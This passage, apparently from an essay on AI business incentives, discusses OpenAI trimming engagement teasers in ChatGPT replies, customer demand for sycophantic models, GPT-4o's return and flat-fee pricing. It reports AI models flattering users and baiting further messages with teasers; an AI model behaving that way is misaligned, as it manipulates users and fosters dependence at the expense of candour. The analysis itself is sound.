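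OpenAI has also made changes that might reduce use. In March 2026 it cut back on teasers in ChatGPT's replies, such as "You'll never believe…", which give people a reason to send another message. It may have done this for users' well-being or because users found the teasers irritating.

Sycophancy is harder to give up because many customers prefer it, as Ibrahim and colleagues found. A company that made its model more candid could lose some of them to a competitor, and the most dependent might leave first. The return of GPT-4o for subscribers also showed that users will pay to keep a model they are attached to.

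Companies that charge a flat monthly fee have less reason to want heavy use than people often assume. The programmer uses a lot of computing power in her six hours a day, so her provider might prefer that she use the model less. The student pays the same fee for fifteen minutes a night, costs almost nothing to serve, and is very unlikely to cancel.
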